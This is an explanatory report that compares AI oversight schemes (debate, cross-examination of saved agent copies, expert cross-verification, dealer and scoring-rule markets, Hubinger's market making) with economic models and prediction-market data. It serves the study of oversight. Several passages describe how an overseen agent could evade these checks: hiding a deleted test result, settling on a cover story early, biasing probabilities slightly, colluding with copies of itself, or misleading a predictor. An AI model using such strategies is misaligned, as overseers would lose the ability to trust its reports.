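| After the report | The results and the finished story | Words that the report uses in two senses |

The copy in the middle row is the most promising source of private information, since it has seen the deleted test result and may not yet have a reason to hide it. It isn't useful if the agent decided to hide the result while it was still working. An agent trained under such checks could also learn to decide early what story to tell. The overseer can make this harder by saving copies at random times and asking about results before the agent knows what the debate will be about.

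How the examiner presents the question may matter too. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses Chinese language models that censor certain subjects, and asks a model whether one of its own earlier replies was accurate. In one version, the examiner tells the model that another model wrote the reply, which removes one reason to defend it. In the other, the examiner asks outright whether the model's last response contained anything inaccurate or biased. These models resemble a witness with a secret more closely than ChatGPT did when it made honest mistakes about trivia.

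Some biases are too small for any single question to expose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* studies a protocol in which a debater reports a long series of probabilities and the opponent can challenge any that are clearly wrong. The debater can shift every probability slightly in the same direction without making any one of them clearly wrong. The paper's remedy is to let the opponent challenge the average error over many recent answers. Averaging over 100 answers can expose a steady bias about a tenth as large as checking one answer could, but it makes more work for the judge. The judge must also be able to find the right probabilities independently, so the remedy doesn't extend to facts that only the debater knows.

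### Comparing two experts

A second witness who saw the same events could contradict a false story even if the story is consistent. In *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk*, Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou (2021) study a decision-maker who consults two experts and can check only whether their reports agree. The experts have the same interests as each other but not as the decision-maker, and each chooses what information to collect.

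In one of the paper's examples, the decision-maker starts by giving an event a 45% chance. Two experts run the same test, which either lowers the chance to 30% or raises it to 60%. Whichever result they get, the experts would gain if the decision-maker believed the test had given the other, so the decision-maker could not trust a single expert. When there are two and only one lies, their reports don't match. The decision-maker can't tell who lied, but can respond with a compromise that both experts like less than the outcome when both tell the truth. Each expert therefore tells the truth if it expects the other to do so.

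This requires the experts to have the same information, because a mismatch between their reports doesn't indicate a lie if their information is unrelated. The decision-maker must also have a response that hurts both experts whatever the truth is. Atakan and colleagues prove that such a response exists when the experts collect the information that serves them best, but not for all information. In the example, a test that settled the question would remove the experts' incentive to be honest.

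Opposed debaters don't fit this model, since any decision that hurts one helps the other. Two copies of one debater fit it better, because they have the same memories and both lose if they contradict each other. However, the model protects the decision-maker only against an expert who lies alone. In the example, both experts would gain if they swapped their reports together, and two copies of one debater could do this without discussing it.

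### How questioning can make decisions worse

The legal scholar Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth," but critics say a skilful lawyer can use it to make an honest witness look like a liar. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi, 2026) presents an economic model in which the critics are largely right unless the witness's own side can also ask questions.

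In the model, a plaintiff and a defendant disagree about a fact, and a court must rule for one of them. In the numerical example, each is equally likely to be right. There is always one piece of evidence, which points to the right side 70% of the time. In half of all cases there is also a second piece, which is conclusive. Each party decides how hard to search, and a search finds either all the evidence or none. The parties can withhold evidence without penalty but cannot forge it. If nobody produces any evidence, the plaintiff loses.

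The difficult case arises when the plaintiff shows a favourable first piece of evidence and the defendant shows nothing. There may have been no second piece, or the plaintiff may have found one that favoured the defendant and hidden it, while the defendant's search failed. Cross-examination tests whether the plaintiff hid something. The defendant's lawyer chooses the test, and a test that catches more plaintiffs who hid evidence also wrongly flags more who hid nothing. The table shows the results for one set of possible tests.

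| | No questioning | Cross-examination only | With re-examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's search succeeds | 86% | 79% | 84% |
| Defendant's search succeeds | 50% | 31% | 41% |
| Plaintiffs who hid nothing but fail the test | – | 44% | 5% |
| Plaintiffs who hid evidence and fail the test | – | 85% | 55% |
| Correct rulings | 76.8% | 73.7% | 77.4% |

A court that could see all the evidence would be right 85% of the time.

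Cross-examination alone does harm partly because it makes true claims look false. The defendant's lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail whether or not the plaintiff hid anything, so the lawyer picks the harshest test whose failure the court will still take seriously. The figures imply that 71% of the plaintiffs who fail have hidden nothing, and that half of those who fail are right about the original dispute, so ruling against them is no more accurate than tossing a coin. If the parties searched as hard as before, cross-examination would leave overall accuracy unchanged and only replace some wrongful wins for the plaintiff with wrongful losses.

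But both parties search less than before. The plaintiff has less reason to look for evidence that may not survive questioning, and the defendant can rely on questioning instead of finding evidence against the plaintiff. In the example, the plaintiff's weaker search accounts for roughly 1.9 of the 3.1 points of lost accuracy and the defendant's for the other 1.2.

Fluet and Lanzi prove that cross-examination alone always lowers accuracy under their assumptions. The result also holds if the defendant knows the truth from the start, as someone accused of negligence might, or if the defendant's lawyer is too honest to question a plaintiff known to have hidden nothing.

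### Letting the witness's own side ask questions

In re-examination, the plaintiff's lawyer can ask further questions if cross-examination goes badly. Suppose an examiner gets an AI agent to admit that its first test run failed, and stops there. The agent's side can then ask why, and learn that the server was down and that the same test passed an hour later.

In the model, re-examination restores the credibility of any group of plaintiffs who fail the test but whom the court would believe if it looked more closely. The defendant's lawyer anticipates this and chooses a more accurate test, so the outcome is the same as if the court had chosen it. Compared with cross-examination alone, far fewer plaintiffs who hid nothing fail, and both sides search harder. Accuracy is slightly higher than it would be without any questioning.

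Re-examination does not always raise accuracy above the level reached without questioning. With a second set of tests, which point towards concealment more often, accuracy is 71.7% with cross-examination alone, 76.0% with re-examination added, and 76.8% without questioning. Fluet and Lanzi conclude that a court should either allow no questioning or combine cross-examination with a safeguard, such as re-examination or questions from the judge.

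This safeguard addresses a weakness in the debate rules of Barnes and colleagues, which let an examiner question ten copies of a debater and show the judge only one answer. If each copy of an honest debater has a 5% chance of giving a careless answer, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of the ten will. The judge could ask to see all ten answers, or the debater's own side could put a follow-up question to the copy that gave the damaging one.

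Fluet and Lanzi's model is too optimistic for AI oversight in one respect, because its witnesses answer every question truthfully. Only the limits of the tests therefore protect a plaintiff who hid evidence. A witness that lies under questioning would make every test less informative. But a developer has more control than a court over the search for evidence, and can require an agent to run certain tests and log the results before any debate begins, even if the agent has an incentive to avoid learning the results.

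## A dealer who trades against insiders

Unlike an examiner, who has to think of the right questions, a market dealer can learn from better-informed people without asking any. The dealer quotes a price, and they reveal some of what they know by buying or selling at it. Market-style oversight borrows this idea from financial economics. It also inherits the idea's main difficulty, which is that people may accept the dealer's price because it is wrong.

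### Used cars

The economist George Akerlof described this difficulty in 1970, using the market for used cars. Suppose a car's quality q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its owner knows q and values the car at q. Buyers cannot see q but would value the car at 1.5q. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them ought to be sold.

At a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. Those cars have an average quality of p/2, so buyers pay p for cars worth an average of 0.75p to them. At a price of 0.8, for example, buyers get cars worth an average of 0.6 to them. If they lower their offer to 0.6, the owners of the better cars drop out, and the remaining cars are worth an average of only 0.45 to buyers. Buyers would lose money on average at any positive price, so nobody sells a car. Economists call the buyers' problem *adverse selection*,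 which means losing money by dealing with a better-informed party that accepts only terms that favour it.

Milgrom's salesman faced equally suspicious buyers, but he could prove the quality of his product, so their suspicion made him disclose everything. Akerlof's owners can't prove the quality of their cars, so buyers' suspicion drives the good ones off the market.

Fairly crude verification could reopen this market. If a mechanic could exclude every car of quality below one third, the rest would average two thirds and be worth 1 to buyers. At a price of 1, every remaining owner would sell. The market would also work without a mechanic if buyers valued cars at 2q or more, because the gains from trade would cover buyers' losses from adverse selection.

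### What a dealer learns from an order

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) studies a dealer with the same problem. The dealer quotes an *ask*, the price at which they will sell, and a *bid*, the price at which they will buy. Traders arrive one at a time, and each can buy or sell one unit. The dealer can't tell which of them are informed traders, or insiders. Competition from other dealers keeps the dealer's expected profit at zero.

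Suppose an asset pays 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false, and the two are equally likely. A share m of traders know whether the claim is true, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the claim is true, all the informed traders and half of the others want to buy, so the next trader buys with probability m + (1 − m)/2, or (1 + m)/2. If the claim is false, only half of the uninformed traders want to buy, so the probability is (1 − m)/2. By Bayes' rule, the claim is true with probability (1 + m)/2 after a purchase and (1 − m)/2 after a sale. The dealer breaks even by setting the ask at the first figure and the bid at the second.

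With m = 0.2, the ask is 0.6 and the bid is 0.4. Over many such claims, 100 of every 500 buyers are informed. The dealer loses 0.4 to each of them and gains an average of 0.1 from each of the other 400, so the dealer breaks even and the informed traders' profits come entirely from the uninformed traders' losses.

After each trade, the dealer revises the estimate and quotes new prices. A purchase multiplies the odds that the claim is true by (1 + m)/(1 − m), and a sale divides them by the same factor. The table assumes that uninformed traders refuse any price more than 0.3 from the asset's fair value.

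| Share of informed traders m | First bid and ask | Average number of trades until the price gives the truth at least a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45, 0.55 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 0.40, 0.60 | 40 |
| 0.4 | 0.30, 0.70 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 0.20, 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.15, 0.85 | never, because the market closes |

A larger share of insiders, m, makes trading more expensive at first, but it also makes prices reflect the insiders' information sooner. The first quotes are m/2 away from the fair value of 0.5, so uninformed traders leave once m exceeds 0.6. With only insiders left, the dealer would lose money on every trade and has to stop. Glosten and Milgrom point out that a closed market tends to stay closed, because the trades that would have revealed the insiders' information no longer happen. It reopens only if the insiders leave or their information gets out in some other way.

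Trading therefore reveals information fastest just before the market fails. But when participants have withdrawn and the market closes, the estimate is still 0.5, and nobody has been misled.

Glosten and Milgrom note that the informed traders in their model may simply be better at analysing public information, without having any secrets, so the same results apply to a capability gap.

### A dealer who misjudges the traders

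These results depend on the dealer knowing m. If the dealer thinks 40% of traders are informed when only 10% are, the dealer treats each order as much stronger evidence than it is, and four more purchases than sales are enough to raise the estimate above 95%. About 31% of the time, the price implies 95% confidence in the wrong answer before it does so for the right one. A market can therefore mislead an overseer while it is open, for much the same reason that a debate can mislead a judge who overestimates the chance of refutation.

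A dealer who makes the opposite mistake, assuming 10% when the true share is 40%, loses an average of 0.15 on the first trade, and the losses soon make the error obvious. The dealer who overestimates m makes an average profit of 0.15 on the first trade, so has no reason to suspect a mistake.

The gap between bid and ask, called the *spread*, is an unreliable sign of how many traders are informed. Roşu (2022), in *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity*, changes the model so that the asset's value keeps moving. In the long run, the spread then doesn't depend on the share of informed traders, because two effects cancel out. If only 1% are informed, an order is unlikely to come from one of them. But the dealer has also learned little from earlier orders, so an informed trader who does turn up has probably seen a value far from the current price.

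A wide spread does not mean the price is inaccurate either. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) covers every trade on the first version of Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. Markets with wider spreads had smaller forecasting errors. The paper's explanation is that niche markets attract informed specialists and few casual traders.

Trading also gives people a reason to use information that others lack. In many groups, people copy earlier decisions and ignore their own evidence, which economists call an *informational cascade*. *Price and information dynamics in financial markets* (Vives, 2009) explains why this cannot happen in the simple model. If traders ignored their own evidence, their orders would reveal nothing, and the dealer would have no reason to charge a spread. Anyone with evidence could then profit by acting on it.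 The AI agents in the mudslide experiment had no such incentive, and they rarely mentioned what only they knew. But copying can return if the asset has three possible values or traders don't know how good other people's information is.

### How much one insider reveals

Each trader in Glosten and Milgrom's model can buy or sell only one unit at a time. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) lets an insider choose the size of the order, which gives the insider a reason to hold back.

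The asset's value v has a normal distribution with mean p₀ and variance Σ₀. A single insider knows v and orders x units. Other people, called *noise traders*, order a random quantity u for unrelated reasons. Dealers see only the total, x + u, and set the price at

p = p₀ + λ(x + u),

where λ (lambda) is the amount by which one extra unit raises the price. Competition makes the dealers choose λ so that the price equals their best estimate of v after seeing the total.

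The insider expects to earn x(v − p₀ − λx), which is highest at x = (v − p₀)/2λ. Suppose the asset is worth 10 more than its starting price, and each unit bought raises the price by 1. An insider who buys 9 units raises the price by 9 and earns 1 on each, for a profit of 9. One who buys 5 earns 5 on each, for a profit of 25. The best order therefore moves the price, on average, halfway to the true value.

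In Kyle's model, this leaves half of the original variance, Σ₀/2. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the variance, so it falls by only 29%. More noise traders would give the insider more cover, so the insider would trade more and the price would reveal exactly as much as before. If noise traders double their orders, the insider's expected profit doubles.

Competition between insiders does help. If N insiders all know v, each takes the others' orders as given and chooses x = (v − p₀)/((N + 1)λ). Together they move the price N/(N + 1) of the way, and the remaining variance is

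Σ₀/(N + 1).

Two insiders leave a third of the variance, four leave a fifth, and nine leave a tenth. In the example, two insiders would each buy 3⅓ units and together raise the price by 6⅔. Both would earn more if they each bought 2½ units, but each could then gain at the other's expense by buying a little more.

This result requires the insiders to compete. If N insiders coordinate their orders, they act like one insider and again leave half of the variance. Two copies of a model with the same files would be equally informed rivals, but they might coordinate unusually well.

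### Rivals with the same information and rivals with different information

When trading continues over many rounds, Kyle's single insider spreads out the orders, so the price reflects the information gradually and reaches the true value only at the end. Holden and Subrahmanyam (1992), in *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition*, found that when several insiders have the same information, each instead tries to trade before the others move the price. Most of their information is therefore revealed very quickly. As the time between rounds shrinks towards zero, it is revealed immediately.

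Insiders are less helpful when each knows something different. In a 1996 model by Douglas Foster and S. Viswanathan, they trade aggressively at first but later slow down, each waiting for the others to act. Suppose the asset is worth the average of two numbers, and each insider knows one of them. Early trading moves the price toward that average. If the price settles near the true value of 50, the insider whose number is 60 can infer that the other's is about 40. Each now expects the other to push the price in the opposite direction, so both would rather wait for a better price.

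Competition therefore works best when insiders know the same things, but in that case a second insider adds no new information that prices could reflect. When each insider knows something different, their trades could add the most information to prices, but they have less reason to trade quickly. Lambert, Ostrovsky and Panov describe strategic behaviour by informed traders as a key obstacle to getting dispersed information into prices.

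### Why anyone would trade with an insider

All of these models depend on uninformed people who keep trading and losing. In a stock market, some people sell shares because they need cash, whatever they think the shares are worth. Without such people, trade can stop altogether. The *no-trade theorem*, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982, concerns rational traders who start with the same beliefs and have no reason to trade except their private information. Such a trader should treat the offer of a bet as a sign that the other side may know more. If both sides know that the other expects to gain, at least one should realise that they are mistaken, and neither will trade.

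A market for checking an AI system's claims would be close to this case, because nobody needs to own a contract on whether an agent's test results are genuine. The organiser would have to either find people who enjoy betting or cover the dealer's losses directly.

Glosten and Milgrom suggest that giving one dealer some monopoly power can also keep a market open. Suppose 70% of traders are informed, so that competing dealers would close. A single dealer could still quote 0.2 and 0.8, the most extreme prices that uninformed traders accept, and lose an average of 0.05 on the first trade. If that trade is a purchase, the claim is now 85% likely to be true. The dealer can then raise the ask to 1, where insiders gain nothing by buying, and earn 0.15 from each uninformed buyer. The dealer recovers the loss after two or three more arrivals on average. A rival would prevent this by offering a lower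 ask as soon as the dealer tried to recover the loss.

In Glosten's 1989 model, the monopolist instead uses profits on small orders to cover losses on the largest ones. This can keep the market open when competing dealers, who must break even on every order size, would close it. But a monopolist also overcharges when insiders are few. Shin found in 1991 that even a monopolist bookmaker withdraws when insider betting becomes common enough.

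### A subsidised dealer with a limited loss

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a dealer that expects to lose money but can lose only a fixed amount. A computer program always quotes a price for the claim, and anyone can change that price. A trader who moves it from p to p′ receives

b × ln(p′/p) if the claim is true, and b × ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false.

Under the *logarithmic market scoring rule*, the trader pays if the result is negative. The sponsor chooses b, which sets the size of the stakes.

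Suppose b is $100, the price is 0.5, and a trader thinks the claim is 80% likely to be true. Moving the price to 0.8 gives an expected gain of $19.27. Moving it only to 0.7 gives $16.70, and moving it to 0.9 gives $14.83. A trader who acts only once therefore does best by reporting an honest estimate, whereas Kyle's insider does best by moving the price only halfway. The rule does not guarantee honesty from traders who act repeatedly, since they might profit by misleading others first.

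The sponsor's loss is limited because the payments to successive traders largely cancel out. Suppose three traders move the price from 0.5 to 0.7, then to 0.6, and then to 0.9. If the claim is true, the first gains $33.65, the second loses $15.42 and the third gains $40.55. The sponsor pays a total of $58.78, which depends only on the first and last prices. Starting from 0.5, the sponsor cannot lose more than b × ln 2, or $69.31, no matter how many insiders trade or how much they know. With K possible answers that start equally likely, the limit is b × ln K.

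The limit also restricts what information the market can attract, because the sponsor is in effect buying information and has to offer at least what it costs to produce. Nobody would spend $200 investigating a claim to earn at most $69.31. To make the investigation worthwhile, even for somebody certain to find the answer, the sponsor would have to raise b to about $289 and risk losing $200.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) compared scoring-rule markets with ordinary ones, in which traders can deal only with each other. The scoring-rule markets made more accurate forecasts, especially on questions that attracted little trading. That fits the theory, because in an ordinary market a trader with information on an unpopular question may find nobody to trade with. The sponsor still needs to learn the truth eventually to pay the traders, which is a serious restriction when the overseer cannot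 answer the question.

### Informed trading in prediction markets

Recent data show that a market can survive many informed traders if enough other people overpay. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analysed 41.6 million trades on Kalshi, an American exchange for contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. They compared contracts about a single person or company, where a few people may know the outcome, with contracts about subjects like inflation or share indices, where probably nobody does.

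As the theory predicts, trades moved prices more in the single-name markets. Almost all of that effect was permanent, which suggests that the trades carried information. The *makers*, whose standing offers other traders accept, earned 1.91 cents per contract in those markets, compared with 0.82 cents in the broad ones, even though informed trading should have hurt them.

Makers made money because ordinary traders overestimated the chance that events would happen. In single-name markets, traders who accepted a maker's offer bet on "yes" 60.2% of the time, but only 30.9% of the markets ended in "yes". Makers lost more on a losing contract (23.13 cents) than they gained on a winning one (16.34 cents), but they won on 63.4% of contracts, which was enough to come out ahead.

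In one market, people bet on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl. Bezos's stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and members of the fraternity bet on "no". Makers lost money to them early on but still finished $29,274 ahead, because other people bought 518,000 "yes" contracts.

Bartlett and O'Hara summarise this with a break-even condition. Makers will continue only if

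s + (1 − α)σ ≥ αℓ,

where s is their income per contract from the spread, α is the informed share of trading, ℓ is the loss on an informed contract, and σ is the amount by which other traders overpay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of trading is informed, each informed contract costs the maker 50 cents, and the spread brings in 1 cent. Other traders must then overpay by about 4.4 cents per contract. In a market without optimists, a sponsor would have to supply that money.

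Bartlett and O'Hara's profit figures assume that makers hold every contract until the outcome is known. They support this assumption with data from Polymarket, where makers held 92% of their positions in single-event markets to the end. They also found that one-sided trading predicted makers' losses in single-name markets but not in broad ones, so a dealer may be able to detect some informed trading while it is happening.

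In *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, Mitts and Ofir (2026) searched Polymarket trades from February 2024 to February 2026 for signs of insider trading. They flagged 210,718 suspicious pairs of an account and a market. The flagged traders won 69.9% of the time and made an estimated $143 million in unusual profits. Profitability was one of the five signals used to flag them, so the selection method partly explains their high win rate. Mitts and Ofir also acknowledge that they cannot rule out coincidence.

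Their most striking example is the American and Israeli strike on Iran on 28 February 2026. In the hours before it, six new accounts placed bets that earned about $1.2 million in total. One of them first traded 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied only a 17% chance of a strike. If these traders knew about the strike, the price still reflected very little of their knowledge. An overseer who relied on that price would have badly underestimated the chance of a strike, even though the market stayed open and eventually paid out correctly.

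Most informed trading may not involve secrets, though. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) reports that Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that about 54,000 of Polymarket's 1.72 million accounts (3.14%) were responsible for most of the movement of prices towards the truth. They identified only 1,950 accounts as possibly trading on non-public information.

### Prices that people cannot interpret

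In every model so far, the dealer understands why an insider buys, and so knows what a purchase implies. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) asks what happens when the informed traders are AI agents whose reasons people cannot follow. Brunnermeier wrote the paper for the annual meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole in August 2026.

Brunnermeier distinguishes asymmetric information from *asymmetric understanding*. With asymmetric information, one trader knows a fact that another doesn't, but both would describe it the same way. With asymmetric understanding, one side can predict how the other will respond, while the other systematically misreads the first because it lacks the necessary concepts. The example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Both sides could see the whole board, but expert commentators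 took the move for a mistake and recognised its value only later.

People learn from a price by working backwards to the information behind it, which requires some idea of how other traders turn information into orders. Brunnermeier argues that if those traders are AI agents that nobody can interpret, "the inversion from price to information fails." People can then no longer extract the information, though it may still be in the price.

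Suppose an AI agent buys a contract to provoke a reaction from other trading programs, not because it thinks the claim is true. Glosten and Milgrom's dealer, mistaking the order for an informed purchase, would raise the price. This is the same error as overestimating m, and it can produce a price that implies high confidence in a false claim. If dealers and uninformed traders recognise the danger and leave, the market closes earlier than it would have with human insiders, as Brunnermeier also predicts.

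The argument is more convincing for some prices than for others. A share price reflects many things, so a central bank that wants to know why it fell needs to understand the traders. The price of a contract on a single claim is easier to use, because an overseer can check whether claims priced at 80% turn out to be true about 80% of the time without knowing how anybody reached that figure. But the overseer can only check claims whose outcomes are known, and a good record may not last if the agents change their strategies. Brunnermeier makes a similar point about economic models, which can forecast well until a change of policy leads AI agents to behave differently.

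AI traders may also learn to cooperate without communicating, which would remove the benefit of competition between insiders. In experiments Brunnermeier cites, simple programs that learned by trial and error coordinated more than language models did.

Brunnermeier proposes separate markets, including a slow and simple one where people can keep trading if the AI-dominated market fails. Brunnermeier accepts that this would make trading less efficient in normal times, and describes the analysis as a speculative look at an extreme scenario.

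Separating people from AI traders could itself cause a market to fail, by Glosten and Milgrom's reasoning. Suppose a market has 30 informed AI traders and 70 uninformed people who will trade at prices up to 0.3 from fair value. The informed share is 30%, and the market works. If 50 of the people move to a separate market, the informed share in the original market rises to 60%, and it closes if one more person leaves. The people's market would stay open, but trading there would add no information to its prices because none of the traders would be informed.

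## Oversight by a market for arguments

An ordinary prediction market pays traders once the outcome is known, but an overseer may never learn the outcome. Markets for arguments avoid this problem by paying participants for changing a judge's beliefs or decisions.

### Paying a liar for each change of mind

Katja Grace's *How to buy a truth from a liar* sets out the basic idea. A buyer wants the answer to a yes-or-no question from an expert who cannot fake evidence but can choose what to show. The buyer promises to pay the expert each time the evidence changes the buyer's mind before a deadline. If the buyer still has the wrong answer at the deadline, the expert has missed a payment by withholding the evidence that would correct it. To earn the most, the expert must therefore leave the buyer with the right answer.

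This scheme needs no opponent, which makes it attractive when only one party has the facts. After arguing one side, the expert gains by revealing the evidence against it. But the payments must outweigh whatever the expert would gain if the buyer believed a lie, and the expert can prolong the process. With 11 equally strong facts in favour of a claim and 10 against, the expert could change the buyer's mind about ten times by choosing the order in which to show them, instead of once by showing them all together. According to *AI safety via market making*, Paul Christiano concluded that the scheme was untenable because an expert could earn more by splitting the information into ever smaller pieces.

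### Training the predictor and the arguer

Hubinger's 2020 proposal, which trains a predictor and an arguer, turns these payments into the arguer's rewards. For a yes-or-no question, training works like this:

1. The predictor states how likely the judge will think "yes" is at the end of the process.
2. The arguer writes an argument meant to move that figure as far as possible, in either direction.
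3. The predictor reads the argument and states a new figure.
4. The two models repeat this until the figure stops changing.
5. The judge, having seen all the arguments, gives a final probability.

The predictor scores well if its figures are close to the judge's final probability. The arguer's reward for each argument is how far the predictor's figure moved.

Suppose a misleading argument would raise a judge's belief from 30% to 80%, and a correction would then lower it to 20%. At first, the arguer can earn a reward for the misleading argument and another for the correction. But the predictor's score depends on the judge's final belief of 20%, so it learns to predict 20% as soon as it sees the misleading argument, and eventually before it sees any argument. By then, the arguer earns no reward for the misleading argument because it no longer changes the prediction.

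Hubinger deals with the splitting problem by requiring the arguer to be *myopic*, meaning that it optimizes only the reward for its current argument. A myopic arguer gains nothing by saving anything for later, so it should immediately show everything that pushes in the more profitable direction. Ordinary training does not guarantee myopia, so Hubinger would use the predictor to help people inspect both models for signs of planning ahead. In debate, a model has to plan within a debate but not across debates, which Hubinger expects to be harder to check than whether it plans ahead at all.

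The proposal can also include cross-examination, in which the arguer would question copies of itself saved with its earlier arguments.

### Where the prediction settles

In equilibrium, the predictor states the belief the judge would hold after hearing every argument that could change it. Hubinger hopes this covers a wider range of arguments than debate, which explores only the best cases for two answers.

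The result is still a forecast of what somebody believes, including their mistakes. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* makes the same point about ordinary markets. Suppose people expect three times as much pleasure from a lollipop as they will get. Competition still drives the price down to the cost of production, so the market is efficient, but it produces more lollipops than people would want if they knew themselves better. Similarly, strong competition between arguments makes them as persuasive as possible, but not necessarily true.

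Private information causes a separate difficulty because the developers discard the arguer after training. Suppose the arguer can read an agent's logs but the predictor cannot. During training, the arguer could show the judge a deleted test result, and the predictor would adjust. Without the arguer, the predictor has no access to the contents of a new project's logs. At best, it can predict the average belief of judges who see logs from similar projects. For questions about one agent's work, the overseer would have to keep an arguer with access to the logs or give the predictor that access.

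### Objections and replies

A commenter on the 2020 post argued that market making is harder for the judge than debate. A debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, whereas a judge in market making has to reach the right answer from arguments by a source they have no reason to trust. Suppose the task is to add 1,000 numbers and the judge can add only two at a time. In a debate, the two sides can keep halving the disputed part of the list, as in the example of counting primes, and settle the dispute in about ten steps. In market making, the judge would learn nothing from a claim about the sum of half the list and would need about 1,000 steps to check the total.

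Hubinger replied that arguments could cite the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. The arguer would report the predictor's sums for the two halves of the list, and the judge would add them. If the predictor is right about every shorter list, the arguer can always expose a wrong total for a longer one. The predictor therefore has to be right about single numbers first, then pairs, and so on up to the whole list.

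The commenter objected that this works only if every question rests on simpler ones. Otherwise, arguments can go in circles. The arguer could defend "8 − 5 = 2" by citing the predictor's belief that 2 + 5 = 8, and defend that by citing its belief that 8 − 5 = 2. Another participant thought judges would find straightforward calculations more convincing, so correct answers would spread from simple questions to harder ones. This seems reasonable for arithmetic, but it is often unclear which of two questions about policy or an agent's conduct is simpler.

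In a second example, both models have access to the results of many coin tosses, but the judge can inspect only one per round. The judge estimates the total number of heads by counting those seen so far and adding half of the unseen coins. With 1,000 coins, 600 heads and ten rounds, the judge's final estimate must lie between 495 and 505. The predictor will learn to forecast a figure in that range, even though its information shows that the right answer is 600.

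The commenter used this example to argue that training might not settle. If the predictor always knew the final answer, the arguer would earn nothing, so the arguer would do better to make its choice of which coins to reveal hard to predict. Hubinger answered that an arguer that chooses its behaviour to influence the predictor's training is not myopic in the required sense. When the commenter asked how to train a myopic arguer, Hubinger said that it would take extra constraints and that nobody knew whether they would work.

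Some questions may also take too long to settle. A commenter imagined asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy was a good idea, a question people have now debated for centuries. If training stopped after a fixed number of rounds, the forecast might reflect little more than the judge's background and temperament. Hubinger would continue training on each question until the prediction converged, but could not say how the predictor would handle questions that take far longer than any in its training. Another commenter pointed out that a prediction might also converge because the arguer had convinced the judge of something false and persuaded them to stop reading.

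### The first experiments with language models

*From Competition to Coordination* tested a simplified version with 16 language models. The experimenters prompted the same model to act as both predictor and arguer, without training it for either role. The predictor gave a probability and its reasons. The arguer then wrote one sentence meant to move the probability as far as possible, and the predictor answered again. This repeated until the predictor had made ten predictions or its last three were within 0.2 of one another.

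The table shows the average change in the predictor's accuracy from its first answer to its last, in percentage points, for three families of models.

| Test | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday moral dilemmas (Scruples) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| General knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
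| Moral common sense (ETHICS) | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Judgements about fairness (ETHICS) | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. OpenAI's two open models lost accuracy in eight of their ten combinations. The largest gain was 20 points, for Qwen 14B on fairness.

The baseline makes it hard to attribute these gains to market making. The predictor had up to ten attempts, while the baseline counted only its first, so a model that simply reconsidered its answer might have improved as much. The stopping rule was also loose, since a model that answered 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 counted as settled even though it had changed sides. The paper reports that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but gives no table of the debate results and says debate sometimes produced larger relative gains.

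No model in these experiments had private information. The arguer saw the question and the predictor's answer, and had the same weights as the predictor. It was also instructed not to make anything up. The experiments therefore did not test an arguer that knows more than the predictor or wants to deceive it, and the paper lists robustness to deceptive agents as an open question.

### Inspecting information before paying

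In another kind of market, sellers offer facts to a buyer who has a decision to make. This market has to overcome a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described, the *buyer's inspection paradox*. Buyers cannot tell what information is worth until they have seen it, but by then they no longer need to pay for it.

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) proposes a solution called the Information Bazaar. The buyer sends a language model to read what the sellers offer. The model buys the pieces that are worth their price, and the system erases the rest from the model's memory. Sellers can then let the model read everything without the buyer keeping information it hasn't paid for.

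The experiments used 725 research papers and 110 questions, each based on a passage that answered it. In one test, models chose among that passage and two alternatives. GPT-4 bought the right passage and nothing else 17 percentage points more often when it could read the passages than when it could see only their titles. The increase was 18 points for Llama 2 70B and 5 points for GPT-3.5. In the full market, buyers who could inspect passages also produced better answers for the same spending, as judged by GPT-4. Answers from buyers who could see only titles stopped improving after about $50 of spending in simulated money.

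Some models paid twice for the same information in different words, and the order of the offers influenced every model. Rahaman and colleagues reduced some of these errors by having the model write an argument between a character who wanted the best information and one who wanted to save money.

### A seller who hides the correction

Reading a fact does not tell the buyer what else the seller knows. This is the problem that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate with the buyer who starts at 10%, moves to 40% after one fact and would move to 20% after a second. Suppose the buyer has to forecast the event and receives a logarithmic score, as in Hanson's market. If information moves the forecast from p to p′, and somebody who puts the event's chance at r evaluates the change, the expected gain is

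r × ln(p′/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)).

A buyer who has just seen fact 1 uses r = 0.4 and values it at 0.31. A buyer who has seen both facts uses r = 0.2 and values them together at 0.04. A seller whose pay depends on the buyer's immediate valuation therefore earns about seven times as much by hiding fact 2.

The seller knows that the event's true chance is 20%. With r = 0.2, fact 1 alone is worth −0.05, so the buyer has paid for a true statement that, on average, makes the forecast worse than it would be with no information.

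A more suspicious buyer could avoid this. In the example, fact 2 is favourable two times out of three, and would then raise the forecast to 50%. If the buyer knows that the seller has fact 2, the buyer can infer from the seller's silence that it was unfavourable. The buyers in this model don't make such inferences.

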